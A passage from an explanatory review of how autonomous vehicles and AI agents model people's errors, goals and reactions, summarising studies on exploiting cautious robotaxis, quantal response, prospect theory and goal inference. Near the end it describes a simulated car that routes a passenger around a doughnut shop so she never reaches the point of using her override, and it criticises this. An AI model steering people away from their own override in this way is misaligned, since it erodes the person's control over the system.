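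*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019) tested what happens when people discover such a rule. In an online game, a person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. People earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the automated car backed off the bridge whenever the person drove onto it. Of the 18 people in this group, 16 took advantage of this, all of them more than once. One explained that the car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair.

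These people knew they were playing for a few cents and that nobody could get hurt, so real drivers might behave better. But a similar pattern appears in other games. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found in nine experiments that people cooperate less with AI agents than with other people. According to the summary in NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, the participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but exploited it anyway.

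There is less evidence from real streets. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people repeatedly crossed a road for 20 minutes in an area where robotaxis operate. The cars reliably slowed down or stopped for them, and participants' trust in automated vehicles went up. People who reported making more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, trusted the cars more. The researchers suggest that the cars' safe responses to such mistakes had reassured them. But they measured trust with a questionnaire and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether anyone began taking more risks. *Wait or cross?* lists a Chinese survey of 589 people in which those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them.

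Robotaxi passengers have noticed other drivers taking advantage of the cars. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said that "other cars dare to cut in front of it" and that the robotaxi then drives very slowly. Another blamed the robotaxi's strict rule-following for frequent hard braking.

### Adding safety limits

Azaria doesn't think a completely fixed agent is acceptable. A "stupid" car might hit an impaired child who can't adapt to it, or get into a deadly accident because another driver made a mistake. In Chicken, a committed agent's partner loses half a point if she drives on when she should have given way. On a road, the same mistake could kill her, because the agent's rule leaves it to her to prevent a crash.

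Combining the rule with a safety limit would protect the child. The car would drive on predictably when it has the right of way but brake for anyone in its path. However, people will learn about the limit as well as the rule, and anyone willing to step into the road can then make the car give way.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times, while a passenger was ready to cut its power. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians responsible said they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without him there.

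Trains also have emergency brakes, but they take so long to stop that nobody can rely on them. Cars on fast roads are similar. The safety limit undermines the rule mostly at low speeds, where braking works well. Slow roads are also where a car is most likely to meet children and people who step out without looking, so removing the limit there would do far more harm than good.

An agent can instead penalize exploitation without endangering anyone. The other 37 people in Cooper and colleagues' study met a car that normally followed the right-of-way rules. If someone forced it off the bridge, it honked, and in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the way for about 18 seconds, which limited that person's pay for the round to at most 2 cents. Of the 31 people who forced it off at least once, 14 never did so again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016).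 This is a version of Godfather that limits how severe the punishment can be.

The horn may have contributed to the effect. Cooper and colleagues had the impression that people didn't understand the car's behavior without it, although answers to their exit survey suggest that the punishment itself mattered more. The bigger obstacle is that these people met the same car 20 times. A pedestrian may never meet a particular robotaxi again, so it can rarely delay her the next time. She might still learn from what the rest of the fleet does. *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes how this learning works when a long-lived player always takes the same action. The short-lived players it meets come to expect that action and best-respond to it.

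Soni and Fox's vehicle instead chose at random between full and half speed at each step of a possible conflict, with probabilities from a version of the game Chicken spread over many small moves. It became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but the pedestrian could never be certain that it would. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is weak evidence of how assertive they were, because the experimenters moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the study didn't compare it with one that always yielded. The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds, so they probably weren't very afraid of colliding.

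The threat can come from the law instead of the agent. In the virtual-reality experiment behind *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, traffic rules and their enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both automated and human-driven cars. Millard-Ball expects that some cities may respond to cautious cars by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and policing jaywalkers more strictly. Others could give pedestrians more of the street and let the cars go slowly. The first option keeps the cars moving by making pedestrians do more of the adapting, including those who gain nothing from the cars.

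Robotaxis already in service don't follow a simple rule of either kind. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that in one week in San Francisco, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. So a person at the kerb has to guess what the car has predicted about her, even at a marked crosswalk, where the law is supposed to settle who goes first.

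Their overall safety record is nevertheless good. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes an insurance institute's four-city study that found Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. An agent can evidently be safer than people without being fully predictable, though a crash count doesn't include the pedestrians who waited because they couldn't tell what the car would do.

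## How far does it help to assume that people make random or systematic errors?

An agent that plans around predictions can at least allow for people's mistakes. Azaria's second design does this by adding noise to the human model, so that every action gets some probability, including the poor ones. The standard version is quantal response, a model in which people usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one:

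P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′))

P(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, u(a) is what that action is worth to her, and the sum covers every action a′ available to her. The number λ (lambda) measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If λ is 0, she picks at random, and as λ grows she gets closer to always picking the best action.

Suppose yielding is worth 1 to a driver and driving on is worth 0. She meets the agent from the earlier example, which can either take a safe 5 points or act boldly, earning 10 if she yields and losing 10 if she doesn't.

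| λ | Chance that she yields | Agent's expected points from acting boldly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.1 |
| Infinite (perfectly rational) | 100% | 10 |

An agent that assumes she is perfectly rational acts boldly, but one that assumes a λ of 1 acts cautiously. The two actions are equally good when λ is about 1.1, which means she yields 75% of the time.

Only differences in utility matter, so adding 100 to the utility of both her options doesn't change how likely she is to choose each one. Multiplying both utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so a λ estimated from a game played for cents won't apply to driving. Larger mistakes are also less likely than smaller ones. At a λ of 1, she drives on 27% of the time if that gives her 1 unit less utility than her other option, but less than 1% of the time if it gives her 5 units less.

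Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people to compare two lights or two sounds and found that they made more mistakes when the two were nearly equal. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought it into game theory. In their equilibrium, all players choose noisily, and their beliefs about one another match that noisy behaviour. Researchers in robotics call the same choice rule Boltzmann rationality, and often apply it only to the human.

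### What noise can and can't repair

Assuming that people make random errors can help when an agent would otherwise pick actions that look good only by chance. In the earlier example of twenty similar situations with three people observed in each, all three yielded in about eight, so counting each situation separately made yielding look certain there. A designer who fits a single λ to all 60 observations will estimate it at about 1.1 and correctly value the bold action at about 5 points in every situation. But this works only if the designer knows people's utilities and the same λ fits every situation.

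Assuming that people choose noisily can make an agent less careful, because noise pulls its predictions towards an even split. Suppose a driver gains 1 by driving on rather than yielding, and always drives on. A model with a λ of 1 gives her a 27% chance of yielding, which is too optimistic.

A noisy model also doesn't guarantee a good plan against real people. The selfish planner in the single-track road game allowed for people's poor moves but did no better than simply giving way.

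### When people err in the same direction

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues had 17 people play maze games with uncertain rewards. Twelve passed up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a path worth about 0.9 points over one worth 1.1 on average, which usually paid 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 8.4.

Quantal response can't predict that most people will pick the worse of two options. When its rationality parameter, λ, is above zero, the better option is more likely, and when λ is zero, the model predicts an even split. A model of random errors therefore won't predict the choices of people who all give too much weight to small risks.

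This limit comes from assuming that people's errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. One way to derive quantal response is to suppose that people misjudge the value of each action by a random amount of this kind and take whichever looks best. Goeree and colleagues describe what can happen without that assumption. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and a person always judges the second correctly. She overrates the first by 2 nine times out of ten and underrates it by 18 one time in ten. Her errors average zero, yet she picks the worse action 90% of the time.

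*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that the general form of the theory can fit any behaviour in any game written as a table of payoffs, so no experiment could refute it. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications keep the standard assumption about errors and so make testable predictions. That is a fair defence, but the same assumption rules out a bias that people share, so a designer who expects such a bias has to specify it.

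Kwon and colleagues use prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It bends both the rewards and the probabilities before the person compares her options. A gain of R feels like Rᵃ, and a loss of the same size feels like −kRᵇ. If a and b are below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. If k is above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please. A probability p counts as

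w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and if γ (gamma) is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. With a γ of 0.6, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 13%. The 25-point long shot then looks worth more than 3 points, and the path with the small risk of a large loss looks worth only about 0.1. So a single bias can explain why the same people gambled in one place and played safe in another. The model then feeds these distorted values into the quantal response formula, which leaves room for random slips as well.

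Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to each person's play in one maze and used it to predict that person's play in the other. It did so better than plain quantal response (p < 0.05).

Their driving study is harder to interpret. Thirty people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, but if they stopped, they would pay a fee for returning the car late. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although speeding up would have lost them less money on average. Prospect theory explains this as overrating a small risk. But most people also stopped when the chance was 95%. Some may simply stop at yellow lights, or dislike breaking the law whatever the fine.

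### A robot that expects caution

The same team tested whether the model makes an agent more useful. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. One tower was stable and always earned 20 points. The other earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Of 50 people asked online, 84% chose the stable tower.

Overweighting small probabilities can't explain this choice, because it would make the 20% chance of success look better than it is, but diminishing returns can. If people value points at their square root, the risky tower's 105 points count as 10.2 and the stable tower's 20 points count as 4.5. Even if people treat the 20% chance as 26%, the risky tower is worth only 2.7. Quantal response with a λ of 1 then predicts that 86% of people will choose the stable tower.

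The writer chose these values, and many others would fit just as well. Kwon and colleagues fitted their model to the online choices and then tested it on the same choices, so its close fit is only weak evidence for the model.

The laboratory test is more informative. Ten people had ten practice rounds and then built one tower with each of two versions of the robot. One version used plain quantal response and predicted that people would build the risky tower. People built the stable one in 75% of trials, and the robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the version that used prospect theory, people finished sooner (p < 0.05) and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance, though the difference in distance was borderline.

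The experiment was small, with ten people and two recorded rounds each, and the payoffs seem designed to make the two models' predictions differ. When one option was clearly better in the driving study, people chose it 93% of the time. Systematic errors may therefore matter mostly when a person's options are close in value. Choosing the slightly worse option does the person little harm, but it can still ruin the agent's plan, as it did when the robot and the person reached for the same cup.

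Other papers put the same biases into more general games. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Behavioral Economics* combines risk aversion with quantal response and proves that the resulting equilibria are practical to compute in a wide class of games, whereas ordinary equilibria often are not. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) studies games between AI agents that maximise expected utility and modelled humans who follow prospect theory.

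### People who can only plan so far ahead

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) argue in *More Than Irrational* that much suboptimal behaviour is a rational choice given a person's cognitive limits and mistaken beliefs.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding that route takes more planning, even if the route isn't any longer. Quantal response can't produce this switch, because it depends on how good each option is and not on how hard the option is to find.

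Their model gives each person a planning budget b, the number of steps for which she searches before acting:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) × π(a | s, b)

Here s is the situation, p(b) is the chance that she uses budget b, and π(a | s, b) is the chance that a search of that length leads her to action a. The sum is over all budgets. Computing it takes no longer than running the longest search, because that search also produces the result of every shorter one.

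In simulated mazes, the model predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But Jacob and colleagues had generated those moves with their own model, so it was bound to do well. The gains were much smaller with data from real people. In 948 games, one player described a colour and another had to pick it out of three. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version (82.7% against 83.5%). In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method and 42.1% for a program that only imitated recorded play.

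The estimated budgets were larger for stronger chess players and in games that gave players more time. An agent might use an estimate of how far ahead someone can see to decide when to step in. Jacob and colleagues suggest that it could give the person in the maze a hint at the start of the harder route, but they did not test such an agent.

### People who repeat the same mistake

Quantal response models usually treat each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a man who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the agent already knows his goal and the length of each route, the standard quantal response model still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

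Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(λJ(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from always following policy π. Each action the person takes makes the agent assign more probability to the policies that would have produced it. Suppose there are only two kinds of walker. One favours route B and has a starting probability of 73%, the other favours route A and has 27%, and both take their favourite route on nine days out of ten. Before seeing the walker choose, the agent gives route A about a 32% chance. After the walker takes route A once, the agent gives it about a 70% chance for the next day, and after four days on route A, nearly 90%.

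A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The training favoured policies that score well and differ from one another. The method needs no human data, but it does need a known reward, and it assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time.

They tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The new model picked up each player's habits within a single game of less than three minutes, and did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had learned from other people's games in the same kitchens.

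This is good evidence that people's mistakes are consistent, at least over a few minutes. The evidence that an agent can use this consistency is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained agents to play a cooking game with partners drawn from their model, then tested them with a human proxy, not with people. These agents scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann partners. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that couldn't, even though only agents with memory could have learned a partner's habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory were harder to train. Another possible explanation is that most of the benefit came from practising with varied partners.

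### Measuring how rational a teammate is

A single λ also can't represent the fact that people find some situations harder than others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing it with a function of the situation. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) estimates such a function from the play of 45 people. Each person walked to a workstation on 16 different boards, while a program tried to infer their destination and fetch the right tool.

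For every square, the researchers calculated R, the share of moves from that square that kept people on a shortest path. They then set

λ ∝ 1/|log(R + ε)| − 1/|log ε|

where ε is a tiny constant, 0.00001. People visited 399 squares. In about 60% of these, R was close to 1, and in about 30% it was between 0.5 and 0.9. In the remaining 10% it was close to 0, mostly because only one person had passed through and had taken a wrong turn.

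The estimates can be very unstable. If only one person crosses a square, the formula gives about 100,000 if she moves correctly and 0 if she makes a mistake. An agent that trusted the high values would plan as if people never made mistakes, which is the overconfidence that assuming random errors should prevent. Hanina and colleagues expect more participants to smooth the estimates, and they consider sharing information between neighbouring squares. They had not yet used the estimates to guide the fetching program.

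### Training with flawed partners

Designers can build known errors into an agent's training partners instead of measuring people's errors. In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to make the best response to a pool of partners with human biases. The examples in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a project page on this work, are confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate) and loss aversion. Bansal and colleagues report better results in the cooking game Overcooked than with methods whose training partners lacked such biases. The approach needs no recordings of people, but designers have to guess which biases matter in the game.

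*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) starts from physical limits, which are easier to measure. In its version of the game Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The simulated partners see and act late, by an average of 140 to 190 milliseconds in total, and then have to pause for another 120 to 150 milliseconds. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each of the 45 partners has slightly different limits and learned to fly under them.

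To check whether these partners behave like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 beginners each fly ten landings alone. They compared 22 features of play, such as how often and how long players pressed each control. On a combined measure of distance, the constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, and ordinary trained programs were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, compared with 1.62 for the constrained partners and 6.12 for the ordinary programs.

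The constrained partners corrected tilts faster than people did, even though their view of the craft was delayed. People took 286 milliseconds and the constrained partners took 131, slightly less than the ordinary programs' 146. The partners could still sense how fast the craft was rotating, which may have let them anticipate a tilt.

All the results on teamwork come from simulated partners. Agents trained with the constrained partners averaged 203 points with new partners of the same kind and 267 with three other kinds. Agents trained by two established methods lost 35 and 48 points when they moved to unfamiliar kinds of partner. This comparison favours the agents trained with constrained partners, which had more room to improve because those partners were the hardest for every agent to work with. When all the agents faced the same unfamiliar partners, those trained by the new method scored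 about the same as those trained by the established ones. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people to test whether any of these results hold with human teammates.

### A mistake is different from a reaction

The people in these models may overestimate small risks, run out of planning time or keep taking the long way to work, but they do so regardless of what they learn about the agent. Simmons and colleagues accept this limit and apply their method only to first encounters, before a person has had time to adjust to the agent.

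The quantal response formula can represent a person's reaction to the agent, because the value of her action can depend on what she expects the agent to do. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, a driver who expects the agent to drive on gets 1.5 points by giving way and 1 by driving on. With a λ of 3, she gives way 82% of the time. If she expects the agent to give way, she gets 3 points by giving way and 3.5 by driving on, so she gives way only 18% of the time. Her λ is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her expectation. The formula doesn't describe how she forms that expectation or how quickly she changes it.

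McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium assumes that everyone's expectations about how others will act are already correct. That may be true of people who have known an agent for a long time, but it isn't true during the weeks when pedestrians are still learning that a new kind of car always stops.

An agent that uses noise to explain everything can also mistake learning for error. Suppose the designers believe that yielding is worth 1 more than driving on, and drivers yield 95% of the time. The agent would then estimate their λ at about 3. If drivers discover that the agent always backs down, and the share who yield falls to 60%, the estimate drops to 0.4. The agent would conclude that drivers had become more careless, when they had become better at getting what they want. Hanina and colleagues' measure has a similar flaw, because it would give a lower rationality score to a person who leaves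 the shortest path to show the fetching program where she is going.

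## Can what a person wants be modelled separately from how they act?

Drivers who stop yielding to a car that always backs down still want to get home quickly, but they have found a better way to do it. An agent could recognise this if it modelled people's goals separately from how they pursue them. Azaria's sixth design does this with a two-level human model. The upper level represents what the person wants, and the lower level uses that goal, the situation and the agent's actions to determine what the person does.

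With several possible goals, the model's prediction is an average over them:

P(a | s) = Σ p(g) × P(a | s, g)

The upper level gives p(g), the chance that the person has goal g. The lower level gives p(a | s, g), the chance that someone with that goal takes action a in situation s.

Suppose 60% of the pedestrians at a kerb on weekdays are hurrying for a bus, and 70% of those step out in front of a car. The other 40% are strolling, and only 10% of them step out. The model predicts that 46% will step out overall. If only 10% are hurrying on Sundays, the designer changes that one number and the prediction drops to 16%. A model fitted to weekday actions alone would still predict 46%.

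Azaria says the upper level must learn from real human data, while the lower level can also train in simulation. Designers can use a simulator to work out whether stepping out now will get someone to the bus in time, but they need real data to learn how many people want to catch the bus. If there are 10 goals and 50 kinds of crossing, there are 500 combinations to learn. With a good simulator, designers need recordings mainly to find out how common the 10 goals are.

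### Does a simulated lower level act like a person?

A program that trains in simulation learns to reach its goal efficiently, but people are often less efficient. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, measured this difference in a version of the building game Minecraft, where the player sees a blueprint of a house and builds it block by block. They compared several models of the player, all of which were given the blueprint and so had to predict only the player's actions, not the goal. For the models that learned from people, they recorded 18 sessions with five players.

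| Human model | How it learned | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learner | Simulation only | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner trained by self-improvement | Simulation only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | Recordings, then a search for high-reward actions | 1.98 | 75% |
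| Real people | | | 80% |

The two models trained only in simulation built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The combined model predicted actions almost as well as behaviour cloning and built at nearly human speed. The lower level therefore seems to need human data too, though 18 sessions were enough to make a large difference here.

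### Inferring a goal from a mistaken step

An agent usually has no explicit description of what its partner wants. It can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the partner's reward function from their behaviour, but the result depends on what the agent assumes about the partner's mistakes.

Suppose a woman stands in a street with a café to her left and a bus stop to her right. She wants to reach the bus stop, but misreads a sign and takes one step left before turning round. The observer starts by considering both goals equally likely. After each step, like the simulated observers in the grid experiments, it multiplies its belief in each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would take that step, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

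One observer assumes that she always steps towards her goal. Another assumes that she does so 90% of the time.

| Steps so far | Belief in the bus stop, assuming perfect choice | Belief in the bus stop, allowing 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Left | 0% | 10% |
| Left, right | Undefined | 50% |
| Left, right, right | Undefined | 90% |
| Left, right, right, right | Undefined | 99% |

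The first observer rules out the bus stop after the person's first step. Her second step rules out the café too, which leaves no explanation. The second observer is also misled at first but recovers. It assumes a simple case of quantal response, in which every wrong step has the same loss.

This works less well if she misreads the sign and takes three steps left before noticing. The second observer treats these as three separate slips, each with a 10% chance. Its belief that she is heading for the bus stop drops to about 0.1%, and is still only about 1% after her first step back.

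But her only mistake was choosing the wrong plan. Suppose 10% of people heading for the bus stop follow this plan for their first three steps, while everyone heading for the café goes left. After she takes three steps left, there is still a 9% probability that she is heading for the bus stop. If everyone with the mistaken plan now turns back, but only 1% of people heading for the café do, her first step back raises that probability to 91%.

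Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer that reasons about mistaken plans. It assumes that a person searches for a route until she has explored a limited number of states, and that this limit varies at random. She follows the partial plan she has found, then plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is noisy as well. The chance that it explores state s next is proportional to

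exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal g, and γ is the amount of noise.

The observer keeps many hypotheses at once, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, the observer extends plans that have run out, so it never has to solve the whole task in advance for every possible goal. It drops hypotheses that no longer fit the person's moves, but it can bring their goals back later.

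The main test used mazes in which each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. Some simulated players had to double back for a key, and others used a key too early and could never reach their gem. Eight people watched ten of these runs and judged the player's goal every six steps. The new observer model's estimates of the goal correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumed random errors in single moves. When a player turned back, the second model's estimate often stayed the same, because it treated the return as another random error.

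Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the observer on the moves of five real people, because human judges can be wrong and the simulated players' planning closely matched the observer's model of planning. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the observer ranked the correct goal first 79% of the time in the mazes, compared with 33% for guessing. In a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These are good results, but the observer only had to choose from a short list that included the true goal.

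### When opposite goals produce the same behaviour

An observer can't determine what someone wants from her behaviour, however much of it he sees, without assuming something about how rational she is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For every planner there is an opposite one that treats R exactly as the original treats −R. The opposite planner with reward −R therefore produces the same behaviour as the original planner with reward R.

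For example, suppose catching the bus is worth 10 to a woman and missing it is worth 0. If she maximises her reward, she runs for the bus. She would also run if catching it were worth −10, missing it were worth 0, and she always picked the action with the lowest reward. Both descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't show which is right. An agent trying to help her would hold the bus if it believed the first description and send it away if it believed the second.

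Other absurd explanations fit her behaviour just as well. She might want nothing and run for buses only because she is built to. Or she might want to do exactly what she does at each moment, which would mean she has never made a mistake.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed description is about as simple as the original. Explanations in which the person wants nothing, or never makes mistakes, are among the simplest because they require little more than a record of the person's behaviour.

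A sensible account is probably longer, since it also has to specify her biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate how much they valued the chocolate from the effect of the number. The researchers prove their results about the absurd explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that sensible accounts are longer.

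### Assumptions, answers and explanations

The problem is much less severe if the observer can assume that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption rules out the woman who always picks the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention evidence that even 18-month-old infants help adults whose plans have failed.

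People disagree about what is rational in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about risk when asked which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An agent that only assumes people are generally competent also can't tell whether a volunteer in the cooking game fetches distant tomatoes because she likes them or because she has overlooked the onions.

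Azaria suggests asking people what they want, because he is wary of inverse reinforcement learning, which bases the whole human model on actions. People could answer survey questions and explain some of their actions, which either the system picks at random or they choose themselves. An agent could also ask about particular actions and learn which ones are worth asking about.

An agent can learn more from a single answer than from a lot of further observation. Suppose the two explanations for the tomatoes are equally likely, and both predict that she will fetch tomatoes every time. After a hundred more trips, the probabilities are still 50% each. But if her answer to "Why tomatoes?" is right 80% of the time, the explanation she gives becomes 80% likely. Her answer should also change what the agent does. If she likes tomatoes, the agent can fetch some too, and if she has overlooked the onions,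 it can point them out.

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. A good question for telling them apart is who she thought would win, because the two explanations involve different beliefs.

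Answering a question is also behaviour, so an agent that relies on people's answers has to assume that they mostly tell the truth and know what they want. Azaria notes that people may not be fully aware of what they want or may prefer not to reveal it, and that some will misreport it to make the agent favour them. It is also hard to design an interface that lets someone describe her complete utility function. Azaria expects actions and explanations together to give a more accurate result than actions alone, but doesn't test this.

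### Helping someone who may regret her choice

Inferring a person's goal becomes more contentious when the agent uses that goal to influence what the person does. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) consider a woman who asks her self-driving car to take her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. She thinks she can resist stopping, but when she gets close she takes the wheel, stops for a doughnut and later regrets it.

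The researchers explain this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that is t steps away feels worth r/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the doughnut is worth 4, and the restaurant is worth 10 but is three steps further on. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut feels worth 0.67 and the restaurant 1.11, so she prefers the restaurant. At the shop door, the doughnut feels worth 4 and the restaurant 2.5. Under the usual discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same fraction, her preference would never reverse.

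At each step the car proposes an action, and she either allows it or takes over, which takes some effort. She takes over if her own best action seems better than the car's by enough to outweigh that effort. The car doesn't know at first how impatient she is or how much she minds taking over, and it learns about both from her responses.

In simulation, the result depended on the penalty for taking over. When it was very low, she overrode the car whenever they disagreed and got her doughnut. When it was high, she let the car drive straight past the shop. At penalties in between, the car first tried the direct route and she overrode it. On later trips it took a detour two steps longer that avoided the shop, and she let it.

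Çelikok and colleagues' framework can represent people whose goals are unknown, but these experiments use simulated people and infer only the woman's limits and the cost of taking over. The researchers decided in advance that she really wanted the restaurant. With a real passenger, the car would have to decide whether stopping for a doughnut was a lapse or a change of mind, the kind of judgement that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be made from behaviour alone.

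A mistake here could take away some of people's freedom. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent can often serve an imperfectly rational person's inferred goals better by taking control away from her. Çelikok and colleagues prevent the most direct form of this by always letting the person override the car. But the detour works by keeping her away from the point where she would use the override, so it protects her less than it seems to.

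A second experiment involves a mistaken belief instead of a temptation. The simulated person overestimates how often diagonal moves fail, and the agent works this out within about ten steps. It then does better than she would alone, because it finds situations in which she will allow a diagonal move. In a variant where the agent holds the mistaken belief and the person is right, the agent learns from her overrides to act much as she does.

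### An assistant tested with people

Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that infers unknown goals, and tested it with real players. They treat helping as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it is at the start. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can't see the blueprint for the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so it can't choose from a short list as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer does.

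An assistant trained by trial and error was wrong so often at first that it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. In an early test with a simulated builder, it built 27% of the house, and the builder's own block changes fell from 200 to 158.

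In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in random order. People needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

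Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The player's action was evidence about the height she wanted, and the assistant applied that evidence to the whole wall.

This is the strongest evidence here that an agent can usefully infer what a person wants while working with her. But the goals were unusually clear because participants had a blueprint to follow. Someone designing her own house might change her mind about the wall. The assistant also had no goals of its own, so the study can't show what happens when the assistant and the person want different things.

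### Partners with hidden preferences

Designers can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar goals by inventing some. In the method that Yu and colleagues used for their cooking agent, each training partner has a hidden reward of the form

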